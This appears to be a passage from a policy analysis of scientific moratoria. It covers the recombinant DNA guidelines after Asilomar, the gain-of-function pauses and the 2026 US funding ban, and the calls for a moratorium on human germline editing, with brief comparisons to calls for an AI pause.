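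The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines without a new law. Few private laboratories used the technique, and the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their existing powers to make those laboratories follow the same guidelines.

There was only a little commercial money in the field in 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, after Asilomar. Restraint weakened once companies and universities were racing to clone the insulin gene, and Yi cites a breach of the rules at Boyer's university, the University of California, San Francisco. One case does not prove that money caused violations, but this one happened during a commercial race that had barely begun in 1974.

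Researchers could also test many of their fears fairly quickly. By 1977 they had evidence that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium. If the early experiments had made people ill or left the risk unclear for decades, Berg's colleagues might have faced a much longer pause and more pressure to break it.

### Did self-regulation head off a law?

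*Pathogen Security* states without qualification the traditional view that scientists escaped restrictive legislation by acting first. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) says the Asilomar scientists announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it on them. Baltimore also defended the decision, saying that things "would have been a lot worse" otherwise.

The NIH guidelines did not prevent the demand for federal laws, which peaked in 1977, after the guidelines came out in June 1976. The Asilomar conference probably increased that demand by bringing the subject into the newspapers and giving Kennedy a grievance. The guidelines could still have helped to defeat the bills, because legislators could reject them and leave a working system in place.

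Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* attributes the defeat of the recombinant DNA bills to organised scientists. It describes biomedical research as an "affected industry" and has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation, 1977-1978". The National Library of Medicine emphasises divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Both explanations can be true, since a divided Congress is easier to lobby.

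West Germany's government also adopted laboratory guidelines, and a minister then tried to pass a law. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* attributes the failure of his plan in 1980 to fierce resistance from research organisations. Both countries had guidelines and organised opposition, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the opposition. A useful comparison would need a country where scientists lobbied just as hard but had not already written rules.

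Krimsky and Scheffler disagree about what happened below the national level. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Krimsky argued that national events had quickly overtaken the local debates. Scheffler notes that Krimsky had sat on the Cambridge board and belonged to Science for the People, so he was not an outsider. Nor was Fredrickson, who ran the NIH. Scheffler replies that historians who looked only at Congress missed the laws that towns went on passing for decades. If those laws count, self-regulation prevented at most a federal law.

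The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar also revived the question of whether avoiding a law was a success. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos described three rival memories of the meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape oversight. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, is closest to the third view. He argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. There is some support for this in Cambridge, where residents reacted angrily to decisions that experts had made without them. But Americans had other reasons to distrust institutions in the 1970s, including Vietnam and Watergate.

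## Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

The fight over a federal law on recombinant DNA faded within four years. The dispute over gain-of-function research began in late 2011 and continues today, so researchers can judge its pauses at several points in time.

In the broad sense, gain-of-function research means changing an organism so that it acquires a new trait or a stronger version of an old one. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily between people or make them sicker. Supporters want to use them to learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or that somebody could misuse the published results. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, argues that the phrase's double meaning has complicated a decade of American policy.

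### The virologists' own pause

In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first recommended that Science and Nature leave some details out of the papers. In March 2012 it instead supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

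Between those two decisions, in January 2012, the lead scientists and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They still defended the research as safe and important, and said they were stopping because of the intense public debate. The signatories of the 1974 DNA letter, by contrast, had worried about the experiments themselves. The virologists extended their pause, and 40 scientists declared it over after a year.

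The people who announced this pause had to observe it themselves, so its adoption is unsurprising. Its effect on policy is less clear. In February 2013, about a month after the pause ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published rules for funding such work. Proposals had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could also arise through natural evolution, and officials above the funding agency had to approve them. The NIH, which belongs to HHS, had discussed a draft with flu researchers during the pause, so the pause may have given officials time to write the rules. But the ferret papers had already exposed the lack of a policy, and officials might well have written one without the pause.

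### Two statements and a funding pause

In 2014 American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain a dangerous pathogen.

In July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that such research "can be performed safely and is essential" and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately.

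On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. According to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014), it also encouraged scientists already doing such work to stop, whoever was funding it. The funding pause was to last until the government completed a public review and adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

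The government had granted much of the Cambridge Working Group's request within three months, including tying the pause to an assessment. The funding pause did not cover privately funded work or any other pathogens. The group plausibly influenced the decision, but this is uncertain because Epstein describes the pause as a response to the accidents, which had also prompted the group's statement.

Opponents of the pause spoke up within a week of its announcement, at an NSABB debate reported in *Researchers warn of public cost of moratorium on GOF funding* (Serebrov, 2014). Scientists for Science responded directly to the call for a pause, but the government then imposed one, so the group did not leave the callers further from their aim. By the test used earlier for AI, its statement was opposition but not backlash. The statement may have helped to keep the pause narrow, and officials' correspondence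 from that summer could show whether it did.

### The review that replaced the pause

The public review took more than two years. It included two symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper that the NIH commissioned. The NSABB made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS adopted a review framework in December 2017 and ended the pause for its own agencies after 38 months. No other department wrote an equivalent framework, so the pause formally continued for the rest of the government.

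The framework applied to research likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. In the framework's first seven years, HHS reviewed only four proposals. It approved two that the pause had frozen, with changes to reduce their risks. It funded a third without its most dangerous part and rejected the fourth in 2024.

That number seems too low. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the work escaped review. According to Reason (2025), critics think the rules never restricted the most dangerous experiments. The pause led to a new rule, but there is little evidence that the rule changed what laboratories did.

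### Did the pauses reduce research?

No published study seems to have measured how the pauses of 2012 and 2014 affected publications, grants, staffing or the movement of research abroad. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, come closest for publications. They used machine learning to find about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Authors at American institutions contributed to about 53% and authors at Chinese institutions to about 21%.

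These totals can't show whether American output fell after October 2014 or whether China's share grew, because the report doesn't break them down by year. They also cover far more than the disputed work, including experiments that weaken pathogens. Schuerger and colleagues also surveyed scientists, but only 14 replied, about 4% of those contacted.

Even yearly counts of the right papers might not settle the question. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) quotes an estimate by Michael Imperiale, a former NSABB member, that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the research of concern. Suppose each of them published two such papers a year, or 24 in all. Chance alone would often move the yearly total by up to

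1.96 × √24 ≈ 10 papers

in either direction. A pause would have to remove about 40% of a year's papers before anyone could distinguish its effect from chance. Over three years the threshold falls to about 23%. Papers also appear long after the experiments they describe, so the first year of a pause would mostly contain work done before it.

There is better evidence on interruptions to NIH grants in general. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) studied laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. From three months before the delay to a year after it, they spent 50% less than they otherwise would have, and over 90% less in the worst month. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants were less affected.

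Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, then followed the staff through earnings and tax records, using a difference-in-differences design like that of the Italian ChatGPT study. In laboratories that depended on a single major grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. The figure combines people who moved abroad with people who had no job, so it doesn't measure emigration alone.

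Neither result applies neatly to gain-of-function research. The 2014 pause lasted far longer than a typical delay, which suggests larger effects. But it stopped only certain projects, so a laboratory could move its staff to other work. The only direct evidence about careers is anecdotal. According to the NZ Herald, the bird flu researcher Troy Sutton told his wife during the pause that it might be time to leave academic research.

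Judging the harm from losing research would also require knowing how valuable the research is. In *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), seven of eight experts said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

### COVID-19 revives the argument

The COVID-19 pandemic began in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. Many virologists think the virus came from an animal, but the evidence is not conclusive for either an animal or a laboratory origin. The NIH had helped fund the Wuhan laboratory's research on altered bat coronaviruses, starting while the 2014 pause was in force. It had decided that the pause did not cover the grant, as long as the work stopped if an altered virus grew much better than the original.

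At hearings in May and July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of violating the pause, according to ASBMB, an American society of biochemists. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied that the work was gain-of-function research. Epstein says they disagreed on this point because Paul used the phrase to mean any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required the special review.

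The pause had thus given critics a standard by which to accuse officials of breaking their own rules, an effect that nobody could have recorded when it ended. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, argues that scientists had kept the argument among themselves until the pandemic. This is somewhat overstated, since the ferret studies had made news worldwide, but senators were now arguing about definitions that had previously interested mainly specialists.

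Some people asked for more than a pause. In October 2021 the biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in the Washington Post that it was time to stop manipulating viruses in ways that risked a pandemic. In January 2023 more than 150 experts signed a commentary asking for a calmer debate based on evidence. Florida banned gain-of-function research that May.

Congress took a milder course in December 2022, when it required the White House to set a policy for reviewing federally funded research of this kind. The resulting policy, published in May 2024, tightened the rules by covering moderately severe diseases as well as highly virulent ones and by ending exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. But it dropped the 2013 condition that had barred scientists from creating a pathogen unlikely ever to threaten anyone outside the laboratory, a rule that had looked permanent in 2018. Epstein considers this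 the most important of the old conditions and finds its removal hard to explain.

No new pause had been imposed by October 2023, when The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* described shrinking funding for scientists who collected or altered dangerous pathogens. A study that compared research before and after a later ban would miss this earlier decline or treat the reduced level of research as normal.

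### From suspension to ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the White House had written a replacement policy, and the NIH suspended its funding in June. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, the suspension stopped 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

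Comparing these 40 projects with similar ones that continued could provide the missing test of a pause, but a fair test would have to use laboratories that kept their grants. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that the NIH ended more than 2,500 other grants between March and June 2025, so many of the laboratories available for comparison were also losing money or staff. Even in a fair test, 40 projects may be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

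The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily. The policy applies to all biological agents, whereas the 2014 pause applied to three groups of viruses. A single independent body must review borderline projects. Scientists and institutions that fail to report prohibited work could lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping such research would take further legislation.

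CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date. But the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued it and the review body exists.

Some people who had wanted stricter rules were unhappy with the policy. Huxiu (虎嗅网) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter control, as saying that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would hinder the response to future outbreaks.

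| Call | Who could grant it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 pause, January 2012 | Mainly the signatories | Adopted; 60 days became a year |
| Cambridge Working Group, July 2014 | Governments, funders and laboratories | Partly adopted: a US funding pause for three groups of viruses |
| Demands for a permanent end, including Esvelt's in 2021 | Governments | Not adopted in full: a Florida ban in 2023 and an end to US federal funding in 2026 |

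### When to measure

An evaluator would have scored the Cambridge Working Group's call very differently in 2018 than in 2025.

| Outcome | By the end of 2018 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bursts of news in 2012 and 2014 | National dispute about the origin of COVID-19 |
| Hearings | NSABB meetings and two symposia | Senate hearings at which a senator accused the NIH of breaking the pause |
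| Rules | Special review, with two frozen projects approved | Federal suspension, a law requiring a review policy, and a ban in Florida |
| Backlash | Scientists for Science, without a clear effect | Experts' commentary; money drying up even for research that no rule prohibited |

In 2018 the call looked like a modest success that had ended in lenient review, and by 2025 it looked like the first step towards a ban. The later assessment is not necessarily more accurate, because most of the difference came from the pandemic. Even without the 2014 statement, a senator could have attacked the Wuhan grant and a president could have ordered the suspension.

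The wording of the 2026 ban supports this. Its seven outcomes closely follow a list in a March 2012 federal policy, which revived a 2007 recommendation by the NSABB. The list is therefore older than any of the calls for a pause. Officials took it from biosecurity advisers, and the pandemic gave them a reason to stop funding the listed research, which had previously needed extra scrutiny.

The time limits proposed earlier for AI would handle this case reasonably well. The funding pause came three months after the 2014 statement, well within the 36 months allowed for policy. The HHS framework came after 41 months but would fall under the exception for documented links, because the White House had made a new policy the condition for lifting the pause. The 2025 suspension, almost 11 years after the statement, would count only if someone found a document linking the two.

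They would still miss Paul's use of the pause in 2021 and the loss of the natural-origin condition in 2024. Evaluators can record both by keeping the original score and adding a dated entry whenever officials use, change or remove something a call helped to create. Some entries may come decades later. In August 2026, for example, the NIH (2026) proposed replacing the laboratory guidelines it had first issued 50 years earlier, after Asilomar.

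The Hugging Face break-in may complicate evaluation of the 2023 AI letter, as COVID-19 did in the gain-of-function case. An evaluator in 2030 could use a score recorded before July 2026 to see how much had changed before the break-in.

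## Human germline editing, 2015 to 2026

The Cambridge Working Group won a partial pause from one government. Scientists who wanted to stop anyone from creating gene-edited babies have had much wider support, but no government or international body has adopted the global moratorium that some of them requested. Of the three biological cases, this one most resembles the calls for an AI pause. One complication is that dozens of countries had banned or discouraged the work before anyone asked scientists to stop.

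### Patients and embryos

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known tool, cuts the DNA there and relies on the cell to repair it, ideally by copying a corrected sequence that researchers supply. Doctors already use it on somatic cells, for example to treat sickle cell disease. These cells play no part in reproduction, so patients will almost certainly not pass any editing mistakes on to their children.

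Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or early embryos, so a child could pass the changes, including any mistakes, on to later generations. Doctors have no sure way to catch those mistakes before a pregnancy. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, a result called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be correct when others are not.

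Germline editing would benefit few couples, because most people at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. Waiting therefore did patients little harm, which probably made it easier for scientists to agree to a stop.

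### Two proposals in March 2015

By early 2015, researchers expected somebody to publish an experiment on human embryos soon. In *Don't edit the human germ line* (Nature, 2015), Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues asked scientists not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells and suggested a "voluntary moratorium". The request covered laboratory research as well as pregnancies (Scientific American, *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*). All the signatories worked on editing somatic (non-reproductive) cells, and they said openly that a public outcry about embryos could hinder that work. They were asking other people to stop, whereas some signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA gave up their own experiments.

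A week later, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) made a narrower proposal in *A Prudent Path Forward*, published in *Science*. David Baltimore and Paul Berg had both signed the 1974 letter. The group wanted to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing, even in countries with lax laws, while scientists and governments discussed the consequences. They supported laboratory research and did not use the word "moratorium".

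The wider request met resistance at once. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu replied in *Germ-line editing* that the effects of IVF on future generations were also unpredictable when doctors introduced it. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers rejected a stop to research and said that basic research should proceed as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015).

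The conference organisers thought it "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Healy (2015), in *Global Gene Editing Conference Declines To Ban Eventual Use in Humans*, stressed that they had left eventual use open. But a stop that lasts until certain conditions hold is a moratorium under the definition used here, even if its proponents avoid the word. The organisers spoke only for themselves and had no power to enforce it.

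### The American budget rider

A House spending bill introduced on 17 June 2015 included a provision to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from evaluating human-embryo editing (Reardon 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). President Obama signed the final version on 18 December. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, by Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, attributes the provision to the new editing tools and their use on human embryos. The March proposals may have drawn lawmakers' attention to both, but the December summit came too late to have prompted the bill.

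The provision is a rider, an amendment with little connection to the law that contains it. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people in the United States must apply to the FDA and may normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider stops the FDA from accepting applications that involve embryos with heritable changes. It also prevents any such application from taking effect, so the agency's silence does not count as permission. The rider is part of a yearly spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, as Congress has done for about a decade.

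### He Jiankui's twins

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A second international summit on human genome editing was about to open in Hong Kong. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers condemned the experiment for its weak medical reason, poor design and secrecy, but also said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

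Expert opinion had already been moving toward allowing germline editing under some conditions. A 2017 report from the US academies accepted that doctors might one day edit embryos to prevent serious diseases, and it did not call for a moratorium. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that the usual position had shifted from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known.

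He Jiankui reportedly checked his plan against the 2015 statement and the 2017 report and believed he had met every condition. He had not, but a list of conditions allowed him to judge his own compliance. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reported that at least half a dozen scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy and kept it confidential at his request.

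### The call for a fixed term

On 13 March 2019, less than four months after the announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) in Nature. They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Berg, who had first called for a pause 45 years earlier. They wanted countries to promise voluntarily that they would allow no clinical germline editing for a fixed period. Five years "might be appropriate", according to MIT Technology Review.

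After that period, each country could make its own decisions. Before approving a use, a country would give public notice, consult other countries for perhaps two years, evaluate the case openly and establish that its citizens broadly agreed. The proposal did not cover laboratory research. Lander and colleagues argued that the proposal was necessary because scientists who knew of He Jiankui's work had failed to stop him, and because later statements seemed to weaken the 2015 demand for societal consensus.

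Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019) reported that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, agreed that a moratorium "should be put into effect immediately". But US law already barred federal funding for research on human embryos, so his support did not require the NIH to stop anything. In the same issue of Nature, the presidents of the US National Academy of Medicine, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society described plans for an international commission. Cohen noticed that their letter did not mention a moratorium. In a separate *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework*, the three presidents, Dzau, McNutt and Ramakrishnan, said the commission would work towards agreed standards for decisions about germline editing.

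Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer and a co-author of the 2015 Science proposal, did not sign. Inside Precision Medicine reported that her name was also missing from a similar letter to the US health secretary in April. She thought an "effective moratorium" already existed.

### What the word would have changed

Nobody on either side wanted doctors to start pregnancies with edited embryos in 2019, so the dispute was about what a formal moratorium would add. Critics gave three main reasons for thinking that it would add little or do harm:

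- It would not have stopped He Jiankui. One critic quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* pointed out that he had acted secretly and against a clear consensus.
- It would be hard to undo, especially if countries wrote it into law, whereas scientists could relax an informal norm as the evidence improved.
- It repeated what everyone had already said. BioCentury's *Why the international community should fund, coordinate labs* (2019) called it "preaching to the choir" and wanted money for research that could establish when editing would be safe.

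The first objection is strong, since a scientist determined to break the rules would probably ignore a moratorium too. But if He Jiankui sincerely thought he had met the conditions, a flat prohibition would have made it harder for him to persuade himself that his work was permissible. It would also have given the people he told a simpler reason to report him.

The second objection identifies a real difference, since people can always argue that a set of conditions has been met, but nobody can claim that a five-year term has ended after two years. However, some people will treat the end of a fixed term as permission. This happened with the 2019 proposal even though no country had adopted it. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a paper in a fertility journal, states that the scandal led to a five-year international moratorium, and that three other scholars had proposed criteria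 for clinical trials because the moratorium was about to expire.

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that a moratorium or a treaty would work, and proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" among people in the field, backed by existing indirect controls. Patent licensing is one such control. The Broad Institute, which Lander directed in 2019, forbids germline modification in its written licences for CRISPR tools. Nonprofit institutions do not need such a licence for internal research, so the restriction mostly affects companies.

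### How much the law already prohibited

The best evidence on national rules comes from Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96.

| Position of the 96 countries | Editing embryos for laboratory research | Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy |
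|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, sometimes with exceptions | 23 | 75 |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Unclear or no policy | 62 | 21 |

Many of the 75 prohibitions predate all of the calls. By March 2015, Lanphier and colleagues had counted about 40 countries that discouraged or banned germline modification, including 15 of 22 in western Europe that prohibited it outright. According to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), most European Union countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 human rights treaty that forbids heritable changes. Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes. The two counts don't show growth from 40 to 75, because the researchers used different methods and covered different countries.

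The survey classifies the text of documents, which governments do not always enforce. *Response to Levrier* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021), written by three of the survey's four authors, explains that they classified the texts without examining each one in its national context. Baylis, the fourth, had signed the 2019 call, and the Center for Genetics and Society, where Darnovsky and Hasson work, campaigns against heritable editing. The four published their tables, so others can check the classification.

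China's experience shows why enforcement matters. A 2003 health ministry rule prohibited the use of gene-edited embryos in fertility treatment but carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for the general offence of illegal medical practice. The legislature then amended the criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

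### Law, scandal or call?

Some of the work that supporters might attribute to the 2019 call began before it. The academies were already planning their commission, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had formed its panel. China's health commission had published draft rules on gene editing and other risky techniques in late February 2019, about two weeks before the call. The call may still have influenced what these bodies eventually wrote.

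Neither panel called for a fixed-term moratorium. In September 2020 the academies' commission concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. It limited possible first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own. In July 2021 the WHO's panel published a nonbinding governance framework that recommended registries of research, a way to report illegal or unsafe work, and international cooperation.

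The American record suggests that the scandal influenced Congress more than the call did. In May 2019, two months after Lander and colleagues published the call, a House subcommittee dropped the rider from its spending bill. The full committee restored it on 4 June. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reported that supporters presented the rider as a barrier against experiments like the one in China. Some Democrats accepted it for a different reason. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Sanford Bishop, who saw it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for the policy could act. Neither report mentions the call. The subcommittee probably would not have dropped the rider so soon after the call if the call had been decisive.

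The scandal also explains the Chinese criminal law better than the 2019 proposal does, since the new offence closely matches what He Jiankui did. A drafting note citing the proposal would be a reason to change that judgement.

Existing law is the best explanation for why no one is publicly known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since He Jiankui's experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to, but Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature and he did not go ahead. Professional disapproval and fear of prison must also have deterred people, and the three causes reinforced one another. The call's contribution seems to have been small. It won public support from the NIH, gave later campaigners a clear proposal to copy, and suggested a five-year term that some people mistook for one already in force.

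### Ten years, and new companies

In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a longer moratorium, of ten years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced the request, ten years after the Alliance's chairman, Edward Lanphier, had co-written the Nature proposal. The organisations also wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unapproved work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), and no government has adopted the ten-year term.

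Companies including Manhattan Project, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio were already pursuing embryo editing. NPR (2025) reported in August that Manhattan Project, a startup, was the first to publicly announce plans for gene-edited babies, and that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules. In November the three organisations behind the earlier call repeated it in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing news of such commercial efforts.

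The ten-year call did not prevent this activity, but nothing suggests that the call provoked it. Better tools and a friendlier government gave investors reasons to enter the field. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on a new experiment with single-cell human embryos. ISCT (2026) listed coverage of base editing, a technique that rewrites DNA without cutting both strands, under the headline that it "fixes some mutations and creates others". By September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics, the successor to Manhattan Project, was testing its technology on cells.

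Companies have sought to change the rider or looked for ways around it, which suggests that more than professional disapproval is holding them back. Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, said on its website that it was pushing for changes to the rider. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports that Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved.

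Ben Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's self-regulation, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and given time to decide whether the stop should be permanent. The rider still depends on a yearly vote. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is again in the spending bill for 2027, which the House passed in June. If Congress let the rider lapse, researchers could see how long scientists' disapproval would last without it.
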